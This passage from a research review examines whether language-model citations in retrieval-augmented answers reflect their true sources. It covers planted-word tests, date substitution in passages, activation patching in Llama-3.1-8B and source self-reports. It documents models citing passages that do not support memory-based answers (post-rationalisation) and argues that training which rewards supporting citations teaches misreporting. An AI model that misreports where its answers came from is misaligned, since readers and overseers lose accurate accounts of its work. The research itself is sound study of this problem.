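A raw rate does not show how many of the new citations the planted words caused, because the model might have cited some of those passages anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore compare each planted run with a control run that has the same context without the planted words, and subtract:

$$\text{Attr} = P(\text{cite}\mid\text{planted}) - P(\text{cite}\mid\text{control})$$

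The first term is the share of runs in which the model cites the passage with the planted words added, and the second is the share in which it cites the same passage without them. The difference, called the attributable rate, is the effect of the planted words.

Khan and Bhuyan gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct about 500 questions from each of four datasets, with five passages per question. The prompt told it to answer only from the passages and to end each sentence with exactly one citation, or to reply "I don't know". They discarded any answer that broke the one-citation rule. Command R+ marks the phrase a citation belongs to, but Qwen does not, so they copied the four consecutive words of the sentence that had the most characters in total.

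Khan and Bhuyan scored each run by finding the sentence in the new answer that shared the most words with the original sentence and checking which passage it cited. They kept runs in which the copied words did not reappear, although Wallat and colleagues had dropped such runs. Khan and Bhuyan found that the four words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when nothing was planted, so their reappearance does not show that the planting had any effect.

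The table gives the attributable rates for two kinds of passage.

| Dataset | Source of passages | Retrieved but uncited passage | Passage from another question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 14.0% (52 of 371) | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 9.1% (29 of 319) | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 14.8% (64 of 433) | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 2.9% (25 of 864) | 2.1% |

For the uncited passages, the control rate is necessarily zero. Removing the four words restores the original input, and Khan and Bhuyan had the model choose the most probable token at every step, so it gives its original answer, which did not cite the passage for that sentence. For passages from other questions, they had to run the control, and four models together cited such a passage in 17 of 7,625 runs.

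Khan and Bhuyan write in their abstract that on Wikipedia-based questions "roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful". That fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate on QAMPARI is one in eleven, and the combined rate for the three datasets is 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight. Like the 57% claim, the sentence also mistakenly presents a share of planted runs as a share of ordinary citations. The rate on RAGTruth is far lower than on the other datasets. Its passages come from the web and its answers are longer, and Khan and Bhuyan cannot tell which of these differences matters. They advise against treating a rate from a single dataset as a property of the model.

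#### How the control overturns a rate of 79% to 90%

In a third variant, Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage that the original answer already cited for a different sentence. Counting a citation of that passage anywhere in the new answer gave rates of 79% to 90% across the four datasets. Without a control, these rates would look like evidence that Qwen nearly always follows planted words.

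The control rate was 100% because Khan and Bhuyan had selected passages that the original answer cited, so repeating the original run always produced a citation. On Natural Questions, the model cited the passage in 69 of 69 runs without the planted words and in 58 of 69 with them. Across the datasets, planting the words lowered the citation rate by 10 to 21 percentage points. When they counted only citations for the sentence whose words they had copied, planting increased citations, with attributable rates between 10.6% and 19.7%. Only RAGTruth had enough questions in this variant for a reliable estimate.

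The 55% that Wallat and colleagues report for Command R+ also comes from documents the model had cited for another statement, but their scoring does not have this flaw. They counted a citation only if it was attached to the copied phrase. The original answer did not cite the document for that phrase, so an exact repeat of the answer would score zero.

Wallat and colleagues' rates still lack a control, because the citations may have changed on a second run even without planted words. Khan and Bhuyan ruled out random variation by always taking the most probable token, but Wallat and colleagues do not specify in their description of the set-up how Command R+ chose its tokens. If it sampled them at random, it could have cited some of these documents for the phrase on a second run with nothing planted, which would not be surprising for a model that cites three documents per phrase on average.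 The planted words probably caused most of the new citations, but the size of the effect is uncertain without a control run.

Qwen's lower rates do not show that it cites more faithfully than Command R+. Qwen had to give exactly one citation per sentence, so the altered passage could gain a citation only by replacing another. Command R+ could keep its original citations and add the altered document, as it did with the Nixon speech. The two experiments also differed in how the planted words were chosen and which runs were counted.

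### Search agents trained on correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also asked whether training a model to find correct answers improves its citations as a side effect. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning. During this training, the agent searches, reads the results and gives an answer. A program then rewards it for how well its answer matches a reference answer.

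*Search-R1* (2025) describes a simple reward based on the outcome. In *ReSearch* (2025), the agent earns one reward for the overlap between its answer and the reference, and another for using the required format. *R-Search* (2025) adds a reward for evidence. A second model, which isn't being trained, answers the question from the evidence the agent has written out, and the agent earns more when that answer is right. But the second model can answer correctly from evidence that the agent didn't use, and none of the three rewards depends on whether a citation points to the passage the agent used to write a sentence.

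The table gives the attributable rates for words planted in retrieved but uncited passages, in per cent.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Khan and Bhuyan detected no improvement. The differences between Qwen and the first two agents went in both directions, and none was statistically significant. R-Search followed the planted words more often than Qwen on all four datasets, but the difference was significant only on RAGTruth (3.0 points, 95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8). When the words were in a passage from another question, the difference was not significant on any dataset.

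The samples gave an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points. On Natural Questions and HAGRID, a reduction that size would cut Qwen's rate by about half, so the experiment could easily miss a reduction of a quarter. On RAGTruth, Qwen's rate is only 2.9%, so it cannot fall by 7 points. The confidence intervals are more informative. For Search-R1 on Natural Questions, the interval runs from a reduction of 6.9 points to an increase of 4.2.

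The experiment also tested the agents outside the setting they were trained for. To give every model the same evidence, Khan and Bhuyan turned off the agents' searching and gave them five fixed passages. An agent that would normally search again had to answer or give up, which may be why Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, against 37% for Qwen. The results therefore do not rule out an improvement in citations when the agents do their own searching. They also cannot separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of other training on the same data, because the experiment included no model that had only the other training.

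### What a moved citation shows

In the Heath Ledger example, Khan and Bhuyan write that four words made the model cite a source "it did not use during inference", but the planting test does not measure which passages a model used. The planted words are the first four words of the answer, so Qwen may have copied them from passage 4 on the second run. If so, the new citation would be partly right about where the wording came from, even though the passage doesn't support the claim. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a similar objection, that a model citing the passage after the words are planted may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They have not checked flagged cases by hand to see how often this happens.

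Even if the new citation is wrong about where the answer came from, the original one may have been right. The rate on a planting test is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of unfaithful citations, as two imaginary models that can cite any number of passages show. The first takes every answer from a passage and then cites all the passages that contain the answer's words. It would cite the planted passage every time and score 100%, yet its original citation of the source passage would be faithful. The second answers everything from memory and then cites whichever passage gives the fullest support. It would ignore a planted fragment and score 0%, although all its citations would be post-rationalised.

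The test can show that wording affects which document a model cites. The process that moved Qwen's citation to the plot summary had also picked the Ledger article originally. It may have done so because the answer came from the article, or because the article contained the right name. A reader can't tell which, so the original citation is weaker evidence that the answer came from the article than it appeared to be. Van Dort and Heuss reached a compatible conclusion by studying the internals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where citing relied heavily on matching a name in the question with the same name in the document.

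However, models do more than match words when they choose a passage. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) compared the open model Gemma-4-26B with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with a query. The test used 1,375 items with a known correct passage. In the half where the answer and the passage shared the most words, both were 88.6% accurate. In the other half, Gemma picked the correct passage 64% of the time and BM25 49%. The planting results also fit the idea that word matching is only part of how models choose, since Qwen kept its citation in at least 85% of the runs with uncited passages.

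Some citations may move for reasons unrelated to the meaning of the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan's control only restores the original input, so it doesn't measure how often a citation moves after any small edit. To measure that, they would have to add four words unrelated to the answer. They always planted the words at the end of a passage, and they note that a preference for certain positions could have affected the result. Small edits could matter most on Natural Questions. For 186 of its 499 questions, all five passages came from the same document, so several of them might support the answer about equally well. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the rate is just as high on HAGRID, which has no such questions.

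Post-rationalisation also means that the answer came from memory, and neither experiment tested that part. A test could ask each question without any passages and sort the questions by whether the model could answer. If citations followed planted words just as often on the questions the model could not answer, memory would not be the cause.

Khan and Bhuyan suggest using the planting test during reinforcement learning, with a penalty whenever a citation follows the planted words. The test takes little compute and needs no second model as a judge. But the imaginary model that answers from memory and cites the best support would never incur the penalty. Training against planted fragments could teach a model to ignore them without making its citations any more accurate about where its answers came from.

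The planting test leaves the originally cited passage unchanged. An experimenter has to change that passage to find out whether the answer depended on it.

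## Qwen and Llama: cited answers that ignore a changed source

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a date or number in every passage a model had received, asked the question again, and checked whether the answer contained the new value or the old one. A model that still gives the old value can't have read it in the changed passages, so it probably recalled it from training. The test applies Wallat and colleagues' first condition, that changing the relevant information in a cited document should change either the answer or how the model reaches it.

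Substitution tests are older than most citing systems. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, give the example of a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917. They replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan", and the model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the US fought. Their measure, the memorisation ratio, is

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

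where $p_o$ is the share of answers that give the original value and $p_s$ the share that give the substitute. Answers that give neither drop out. Abbas and colleagues calculate their rate of answers from memory in the same way, but for models that also cite.

### Replacing a date in every passage

The main experiment used 800 questions from ASQA, the set of ambiguous factual questions in ALCE. Each model received five Wikipedia passages per question and two sample answers with citations. The models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling could not change an answer between runs.

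A program searched each answer for a date or number that also appeared in the passages, and found one in roughly 70% of answers. It skipped any value that appeared in the question, since a model could read it there. It then replaced the value with a false one in the text and titles of all the passages. By default, it shifted years by 18 to 40 years, but never past 2029, and scaled other numbers up or down.

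One question was when Apple made the first iPhone. The edited passages gave 1967 instead of the correct year, 2007. Qwen2.5-7B answered that the phone came out on June 29, 1967, and cited passages 2 and 4. The table shows how the test would count that answer and four invented alternatives.

| New answer | Counted as |
|---|---|
| "June 29, 1967" | From the passages |
| "June 29, 2007" | From memory |
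| "Apple made it under Steve Jobs" (neither year) | Undetermined, discarded |
| "1967 or 2007" (both years, no comment) | Undetermined, discarded |
| "1967, but the iPhone came out in 2007, so the source looks wrong" | From the passages, with a conflict flagged |

Abbas and colleagues had not planned for the last outcome but noticed it in the answers of Qwen2.5-14B. For example, the model wrote that the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired in 2029 and added that "this could be an error in the provided information". It flagged a conflict in 140 cases, about a quarter of its total. Llama-3.1-8B did so five times, Qwen2.5-7B once, and the smaller models never. The program detected flagged conflicts using a list of phrases from Qwen2.5-14B's answers, so it may have missed some that other models worded differently.

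A flagged answer can reasonably be counted as coming from the passages because it reports the new value, but it also includes the value from the model's memory. Of the 364 Qwen2.5-14B answers counted as coming from the passages, 140 are flagged answers that draw on both sources. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate of memory-based answers from 13.3% to 20.0%.

### Rates for six models

| Model | Answers from memory | 95% confidence interval | Of these, with a citation |
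|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% (6 of 498) | 0.6 to 2.6 | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% (27 of 417) | 4.5 to 9.3 | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% (38 of 456) | 6.1 to 11.2 | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% (35 of 426) | 6.0 to 11.2 | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% (56 of 420) | 10.4 to 16.9 | 50 of 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% (70 of 446) | 12.6 to 19.4 | 66 of 70 |

The rate rises with size among the Qwen models, but mostly because of the smallest and largest models. The three in between are statistically indistinguishable. A rise is plausible because larger models have memorised more. Longpre and colleagues found a steeper rise in T5, an older family of models. On questions like those in its training data, T5's memorisation ratio went from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Llama's rate is almost twice that of the Qwen model closest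 to it in size, so size is not the only factor. However, Llama's interval overlaps with that of Qwen2.5-14B, and one Llama model is weak evidence about the whole family.

Qwen2.5-7B had lower rates on two other datasets, 4.5% on ELI5 and 2.4% on QAMPARI. These rates are based on four and three answers from memory, respectively, because few answers in either dataset contained a value the program could edit.

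Qwen2.5-7B also answered from memory more often when the prompt included sample answers, 12.6% of the time with four samples compared with 5.4% with none. Abbas and colleagues suggest that samples teach the model to cite, so it makes more cited claims that could be wrong. That would explain a larger number of such answers but not a larger share. The number of passages made no detectable difference.

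#### Citations on answers from memory

In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory included a citation, close to the 93% to 98% for answers from the passages. None of these citations could support the answers from memory, because no passage in the context contained the value stated. For example, when asked when the Seljuk Empire began, Qwen2.5-7B answered 1037 and cited passages 1 and 2, although the edited passages gave 1866. When the same four models answered from the passages, the passage they cited contained the value in 85.7% to 99.5% of cases.

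A reader who opened passage 1 in the edited run would see at once that its date doesn't match the one in the answer. The same sentence and citation would have passed every check in the original run, because the passage then gave 1037.

The label also covers only one value, which may not be the answer to the question. When asked who plays Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, Qwen2.5-7B named Jerry Reed, gave the film's year in brackets as 1977, and cited three passages. The edited passages gave the year as 1952, so the test labels the answer as coming from memory. But the actor's name could have come from the passages, in which case the citations were correct for the name.

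### The size of the edit

Abbas and colleagues repeated the test on two models, changing the dates by smaller and larger amounts, to see how much the result depends on the false value.

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

This is a serious problem for reading the rates as a measure of origin. The model wrote its original answers before anyone edited the passages, so their origin can't depend on how far the dates later moved. If the test measured only origin, each model's three rates would be about equal. It also measures how readily a model rejects an unlikely date, and a model should reject a passage that dates the iPhone to the 19th century. Abbas and colleagues accept this, and write that "resistance to contradicting evidence" describes the quantity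 better than provenance does. They consider the smallest edits the closest approximation to a test of origin, but Qwen2.5-14B flagged 43 of even those.

Larger models react to the size of an edit too. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) gave six models documents in which they had changed the answer by varying amounts. Without a document, GPT-4o put the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation at 20 mg. It switched to the correct 30 mg or a false 45 mg when the document gave that figure, but answered 20 mg again when the document gave 300 mg. Across all questions where the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o kept its answer in 33% of cases and Claude Opus in 59%. The models date from 2024 and many of the edits were absurd (one turned the name Bob Green into "Blob Lawnface"), so these percentages can't be compared with those for Qwen and Llama. They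 do suggest that larger models also sometimes keep their own answer when a source has been altered.

Models abandon their remembered answer far more often when the document is true. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) took questions that Llama 2 and Mistral models had answered wrongly from memory, then gave the models real documents containing the right answer. The models kept their old answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. The truth of the documents may not be the only reason, since wrong memories may also be weaker and therefore easier to override.

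Using dates and numbers may also raise the rates. Longpre and colleagues replaced answers with nonsensical ones of another type, such as a number in place of a person, and found that their model gave its memorized answer more often when the original answer was a date or number than when it was a name. A test on names could therefore give lower rates.

### Titles that still contained the old date

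The first version of the experiment had an error that inflated the rates. ALCE's prompt gives the title of each passage as well as its text, and the program had edited only the text. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could therefore give the year as 2029 in its text. A model that answered "2016" might have read it in the title, but the test counted the answer as coming from memory.

Abbas and colleagues found the error when human annotators disagreed with the automatic labels on 18 of 97 cases. The error caused 15 of those disagreements. For 31% to 95% of the answers first counted as coming from memory, the old value still appeared in a title or in the question. The corrected program edits titles and discards cases where the old value remains in the question.

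| Model and dataset | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ASQA | 12.4% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ASQA | 18.7% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ASQA | 22.3% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ELI5 | 14.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QAMPARI | 16.2% | 2.4% |

Abbas and colleagues describe the inflation as roughly twofold, which is fair for the two Qwen models on ASQA. The factor was 1.4 for Llama and almost 7 on QAMPARI. The uncorrected rates all fell between 12% and 22%, which they first took as a sign that the finding was stable across datasets.

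Some of the answers that the leak affected involved more than reading the document. Kortukov and colleagues found that models were more likely to keep a wrong answer from memory if that answer also appeared somewhere in the document. A year in a title can therefore reinforce a remembered answer as well as replace one, and a model that answers "2016" may be drawing on both its memory and the title.

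Some leaks probably remain. The program replaces one string of characters, so a model could still work out the old year from a person's birth date and age, or read it where a passage spells it out in words. For six of the 35 answers that Qwen2.5-7B gave from memory, the model could not produce the value when asked without any passages. Leaks could explain some of the six, although the passages may also have helped the model recall a fact it could not retrieve unaided. Excluding every case affected by the known faults in the program's handling of numbers changes the rate for Qwen2.5-7B only slightly, from 8.2% to 8.0%.

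### Human labels and discarded cases

After the correction, three graduate students judged 120 of Qwen2.5-14B's answers, half from each class, without seeing the automatic labels. Individually, they agreed with the labels 77% to 82% of the time. Their majority vote agreed in 82.8% of the 116 cases that had a label, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.658. Pairs of students agreed with each other slightly less often, 75% to 81% of the time.

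In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the program had counted the answer as coming from the passages and the annotators thought it came from memory. Fifteen of those answers followed the passage while objecting to it. Abbas and colleagues attribute the disagreements to a weakness of blind judging, in which annotators take a plainly false answer for the model's own mistake even when it copies the passage. But the annotators had some reason to label the answers with objections as they did, since the model had also given the value it remembered. The disagreement is largely about how to classify an answer with two sources. The other five models seldom produced such answers, and nobody has checked their labels against human judgement since the correction.

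The test also leaves out undetermined answers, which made up between 19% and 24% of the answers with an editable value. For Qwen2.5-14B, the share of all such answers that came from memory would be about 10% if none of the undetermined ones did and 33% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely. In their own experiment, Longpre and colleagues read 40 answers that matched neither the original value nor the substitute. Almost half were invented and appeared nowhere in the passage, and a fifth were variants of one of the two values, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam". If the undetermined answers from Qwen and Llama were similar, a stricter program could have matched some of them to the original or the substitute, but many would belong to neither.

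The corrected range is close to an older result from *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), in which 2% to 15% of memorisation remained after all the evidence documents were altered.

### Entailment checking on the edited passages

Abbas and colleagues also tested whether an entailment model could identify the answers that the language models gave from memory. They used DeBERTa, a small classifier, and gave each answer its highest score against any of its passages. Across the six models, the AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.55, no better than chance. Three more classifiers gave similar results, and the average over all 24 combinations of classifier and model was 0.53. Scoring Qwen2.5-7B's answers against only the passage it had cited also gave 0.53.

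Their explanation is post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from memory and cites a passage that agrees with its answer, so the check succeeds. This is a good argument about ordinary answers, but it can't explain these scores, which come from the edited runs. When Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in those runs, it could not have cited a passage that agreed with its date, because no passage did. The cited passage contained the stated value in none of these 35 answers, compared with 96.5% of the cited answers from the passages.

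A competent checker should have done well here. For the Seljuk answer, it had to compare a sentence giving 1037 with passages giving 1866. A program that searched the cited passage for the answer's number would have separated answers from memory from answers based on the passages almost perfectly. But DeBERTa gave the answers from memory a higher average score (0.329) than the answers from the passages (0.214). The second score is suspiciously low, since nearly all of those answers cited a passage containing the matching value. Some sentences may have made other claims that the passage did not support, but the simplest explanation is that DeBERTa missed the changed numbers and judged support poorly on these texts.

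Other checkers also have trouble with numbers. *NumPert* (2025) tested language models on judging claims with altered numbers. When the alteration made a number negative, accuracy typically fell to between 30% and 50%, and many models treated the minus sign as a typing error. Some commercial models improved under other alterations, and showing a model one example of each type helped a good deal. A stronger checker might therefore detect the wrong dates in the edited runs. TRUE, the classifier that Gao and colleagues use, was not among the four tested.

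In ordinary use, when the passage and the answer contain the same date, even a perfect checker would miss answers from memory, as in the Berlin example. To test the explanation directly, an experimenter could use the edited runs only to label the answers, then score the original answers against the unedited passages. If answers from memory tend to be paired with passages that support them, the AUROC in this test should stay near 0.5, even for a checker that reads numbers correctly.

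### When memory and passage agree

The substitution test creates a disagreement between memory and source that is uncommon in practice. For *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) collected 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites and retrieved evidence for them from the web. In CounterFact, a popular artificial dataset, 97% of the supporting evidence conflicted with what Llama 3.1 8B predicted from memory. Both such conflicts and cases of a model departing from its evidence were much rarer with the retrieved text. A citing system usually faces a case like the Berlin example, in which the model knows the answer and the passage contains it.

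Philosophers call this overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives a standard example in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle breaks. It would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so removing one rock at a time makes it look as if neither was a cause. Deleting a passage fails in the same way when the model has also memorized the fact. Value substitution avoids this problem by making the passage and the model's memory support different answers. But it shows which source prevails when they conflict, and that may not be the source that produced the answer when they agreed.

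The test can overcount or undercount answers from memory. It overcounts when a model took the original date from the passage but fell back on memory because the edited date was implausible, and the effect of larger edits shows that this happens. The test would undercount if a model answered from memory as long as the passage agreed and turned to the passage only when it noticed a conflict. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) offers some support for the second possibility. In the experiments it summarises, conflicts often pushed models towards the context in claim verification, while models relied more on memory in common-sense question answering, where conflicts were fewer. The two tasks also differ in other ways, so the conflicts may not be the reason.

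Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) studied the case of agreement directly in *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation*, and reached the opposite conclusion. They concluded that a model with the answer in its context takes a shortcut and hardly uses its memory. They used 1,209 prompts from a set of facts that language models tend to know, and had GPT-4 write a context for each. They then blocked the flow of information inside the model from the subject of the question to the final position, where the model produces its answer. This lowered the probability of the answer by 20% in Llama-2-7B and 25% in Phi-2 when there was no added context, but by less than 5% when there was.

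The problem Mueller illustrates with rocks also affects this experiment. If the context is enough to produce the answer, blocking the route from memory will change little, whether or not memory was contributing. Mueller adds that causes in neural networks often add up instead of duplicating each other, so each may have a measurable effect on the probabilities. The small remaining drop could be such an effect. Value substitution would not detect it, because that test records only which value the model wrote.

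Another result from Abbas and colleagues shows that the test leaves much unresolved. They asked Qwen2.5-7B the same questions without any passages and sorted 425 of its answers by whether it could then produce the value.

| | Followed the edited passages | Repeated the old value |
|---|---|---|
| Could produce the value without passages | 191 | 29 |
| Could not | 199 | 6 |

The 199 answers in the bottom left almost certainly came from the passages in the original run, since the model needed the passages to answer and followed them when they changed. The test counts the 35 answers on the right as coming from memory, and such answers were more than four times as likely when the model knew the value (13.2% against 2.9%). The 191 in the top left could originally have come from either source. If all of them came from memory, the true share of answers from memory for this model would be 53% instead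 of 8.2%. If none did, and the model gave the 35 answers on the right after reading the passages and rejecting the edited dates, the share could be close to zero.

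## Llama 3.1: how a model decides to cite, and whether models can report their sources

When a passage and a model's memory agree, editing the passage cannot show which of them produced the original answer. Van Dort and Heuss instead looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, for the parts that lead it to put a citation after an answer.

### How activation patching works

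A language model passes its input through layers, and this Llama model has 32 of them. At each token, every layer uses two kinds of component to compute numbers called activations. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information already at a token. Activation patching measures how much a component matters to a particular output. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs that lead to different outputs, copies a component's activations from one run into the other, and checks how much the output changes.

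Van Dort and Heuss took short factual questions from the PopQA dataset and ran each one with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." The irrelevant document was a sentence of the same form and length about a different subject. They prompted the model to cite the document with "[1]" if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation.

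After the answer, the model could open a citation with a bracket or end the sentence with a full stop. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before it converts the scores to probabilities. Van Dort and Heuss measured the preference for citing as $D$, the logit of the bracket minus the logit of the full stop. They then scored each patch by how much of the gap between the two runs it closed:

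$$\text{Score} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{irrelevant}}}{D_{\text{relevant}} - D_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

Suppose $D$ is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If copying one head's activations from the relevant run into the irrelevant run raises $D$ to 1, the score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so this head restores half of the preference for citing. Copying from the irrelevant run into the relevant one tests whether the model still cites without a component's normal contribution.

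### From a matching name to a bracket

The process starts with the name that the document and the question share, "Uganda". In the first layer, an MLP changes the name's representation in the document, and later components pass this information to the name in the question. Swapping the activations at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question has the same wording in both runs. Van Dort and Heuss interpret these activations as a flag that the document is about the same entity as the question.

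Many components in the middle layers (roughly 10 to 20) contribute to the preference for citing. A single head typically restored only 10% to 30% of this preference, but corrupting one head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of it. We would expect this asymmetry if the model cites only when several conditions hold at once, because breaking one condition would prevent the citation, while meeting one would not be enough to cause it. In later layers, a few components raise the bracket's logit relative to the full stop's. Since $D$ compares only these two tokens, we can't use it to tell whether a component promotes citing or keeps the sentence from ending.

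Van Dort and Heuss expected a faithful citation to depend strongly on the model's representation of the answer while generating it. They found that this representation was not among the strongest influences on the citation, and they suggest that the model may cite using a heuristic rather than drawing on the process that produced the answer.

This finding is hard to interpret. Van Dort and Heuss also report a cluster of effects at the final tokens of the answer, and they don't explain how the two results fit together. The cluster may exist only because the model predicts the next token from that position, so everything that influences the bracket must pass through it. Patching also detects only differences between the runs. If the model writes "Kampala" in both, copying whatever encodes "Kampala" changes nothing, even if the citation depends on it. The weak effect at the answer suggests that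 the answer tokens carry little information about where the answer came from, but the citation may still depend on the answer.

### Strengthening and weakening the components

To check that they had found the right components, Van Dort and Heuss multiplied the components' outputs by a constant, above 1 to strengthen them or below 1 to weaken them. They tested this on PopQA and then, without choosing new components, on 6,808 questions from HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several documents.

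| Test | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA, missing citations | 1.2 | Over 90% restored |
| PopQA, citations of irrelevant documents | 0.6 | 9 of 13 removed |
| HotpotQA, all the required documents cited and no others | 1.2 | Rose from 0.1% to 2.4% |
| HotpotQA, correct answer and correct citations | 1.3 | Rose from 4 to 124 questions |

The components clearly affect citing, but some of these results are weak. With only 13 unwanted citations, the true removal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 87%. On HotpotQA, the model still failed to cite the correct set of documents for more than 97% of questions. Some failures were differences in format, such as "from Document 1" instead of a bracketed number, so part of the improvement could come from the model using brackets more often.

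Across all of PopQA, strengthening the components produced more correct citations of relevant documents and slightly more citations of irrelevant ones. Weakening them reduced both. The components therefore partly control how much the model cites in general. None of the tests measured whether the model had used the documents it cited.

### Whether citing is separate from answering

Van Dort and Heuss say their work demonstrates that a citation can come from "a separate, heuristic-based process that runs in parallel to answer generation". Their evidence is stronger for a heuristic than for a separate process.

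The researchers did not map the components that produce the answer, a limitation they acknowledge, so they could not check whether these overlap with the components for citing. Their steering results suggest some overlap. Strengthening the citing components raised the share of correct answers on HotpotQA from 55% to 64%, and weakening them slightly reduced the number of correct answers on PopQA. If citing were entirely separate, neither change should have affected the answers. There are other possible explanations, though. For example, strengthening the components may have changed how the model phrased its answers, so that more of them matched the reference.

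The documents also make it hard to separate name matching from real use of the source, because every relevant document both named the entity and contained the answer, while the irrelevant documents did neither. A model that takes its answer from the document also has to find the sentence about Uganda, so matching the name could be the first step of reading it. Testing a document that names Uganda but lacks the answer, such as "Uganda exports coffee", would separate the two explanations. If the model answered "Kampala" from memory and still cited that sentence, the name match alone would have caused the citation. The experiments in which citations followed planted words make this result plausible, but Van Dort and Heuss did not run the test.

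Patching can also exaggerate a component's role, because almost any activations from another run may disturb the output. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) told small Qwen and Llama models that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option, then asked each model to explain its answer. Copying activations from the answering run into the explaining run moved the output by 0.194. Copying them from a run in which the expert had chosen a different option moved it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect was unrelated to which option the expert chose. Van Dort and Heuss report no comparable control, such as copying activations from a run with a different relevant document.

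Patching identifies components but not the routes between them. The experiment covered only one model, and the patching used only questions that share one template. The results make it likely that a matching name helps trigger citations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but it is still a hypothesis that this happens separately from answering.

### What an accurate report of sources requires

If a citation is a claim about where a statement came from, a model that cites is reporting on its own processing. Such reports can be reliably accurate only if the part of the computation that chooses the citation has access to information about how the model produced the answer, and if training rewards the model for reporting that information correctly.

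In the Berlin example, suppose the model has an internal record that "Berlin" came from memory. If training rewards answers with supporting citations, the model will earn more reward by citing Document 1 than by leaving the claim uncited, so it will learn to misreport a source it could have reported correctly. If the model has no such record, rewarding accurate reports would only teach it to guess, perhaps by attributing famous facts to memory and obscure ones to the documents.

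#### Evidence of access

In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested whether models have access to the source of an answer by asking them directly whether it had come from the document or from their own knowledge. They used two OLMo and two Qwen3 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on simple facts such as capitals and authors. As a model processes text, it stores numbers for each token in a cache, which it reads through attention when processing later tokens. They edited this cache after the model had answered but before asking it about the source.

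In one test, each of the four models read "The capital of France is Tokyo" and answered "Tokyo". The experimenters then replaced the document's cache entries with those of an irrelevant sentence. All four models still reported that the answer had come from the document, although they could quote the new sentence when asked. In the reverse test, the models answered "Paris" from memory, and the experimenters then inserted a document stating that Paris was the capital. No model switched to reporting the document as its source. A model that identified its source by looking for a passage that agreed with the answer would have switched, so these reports were not post-rationalised in that way.

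The reports depended instead on what the model had stored in its cache while processing the question and answer. Afendulev and colleagues paired runs in which the model had written the same answer, once with a supporting document and once without. When they copied the question-and-answer part of the cache from one run to the other, the report changed to match the run the cache came from in every eligible case. Copying from a run with the same kind of document never changed the report.

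This shows that some relevant information survives until the model reports its source, but not that the report is accurate. When a model answered "Paris" after reading that Paris was the capital of France, the experimenters treated "document" as the expected report and excluded runs where the model reported anything else. But the model also knew the fact already, so nobody could tell whether the answer came from the document or from memory. The stored information may record that the document was relevant, that the model used it, or both, and Afendulev and colleagues don't settle which.

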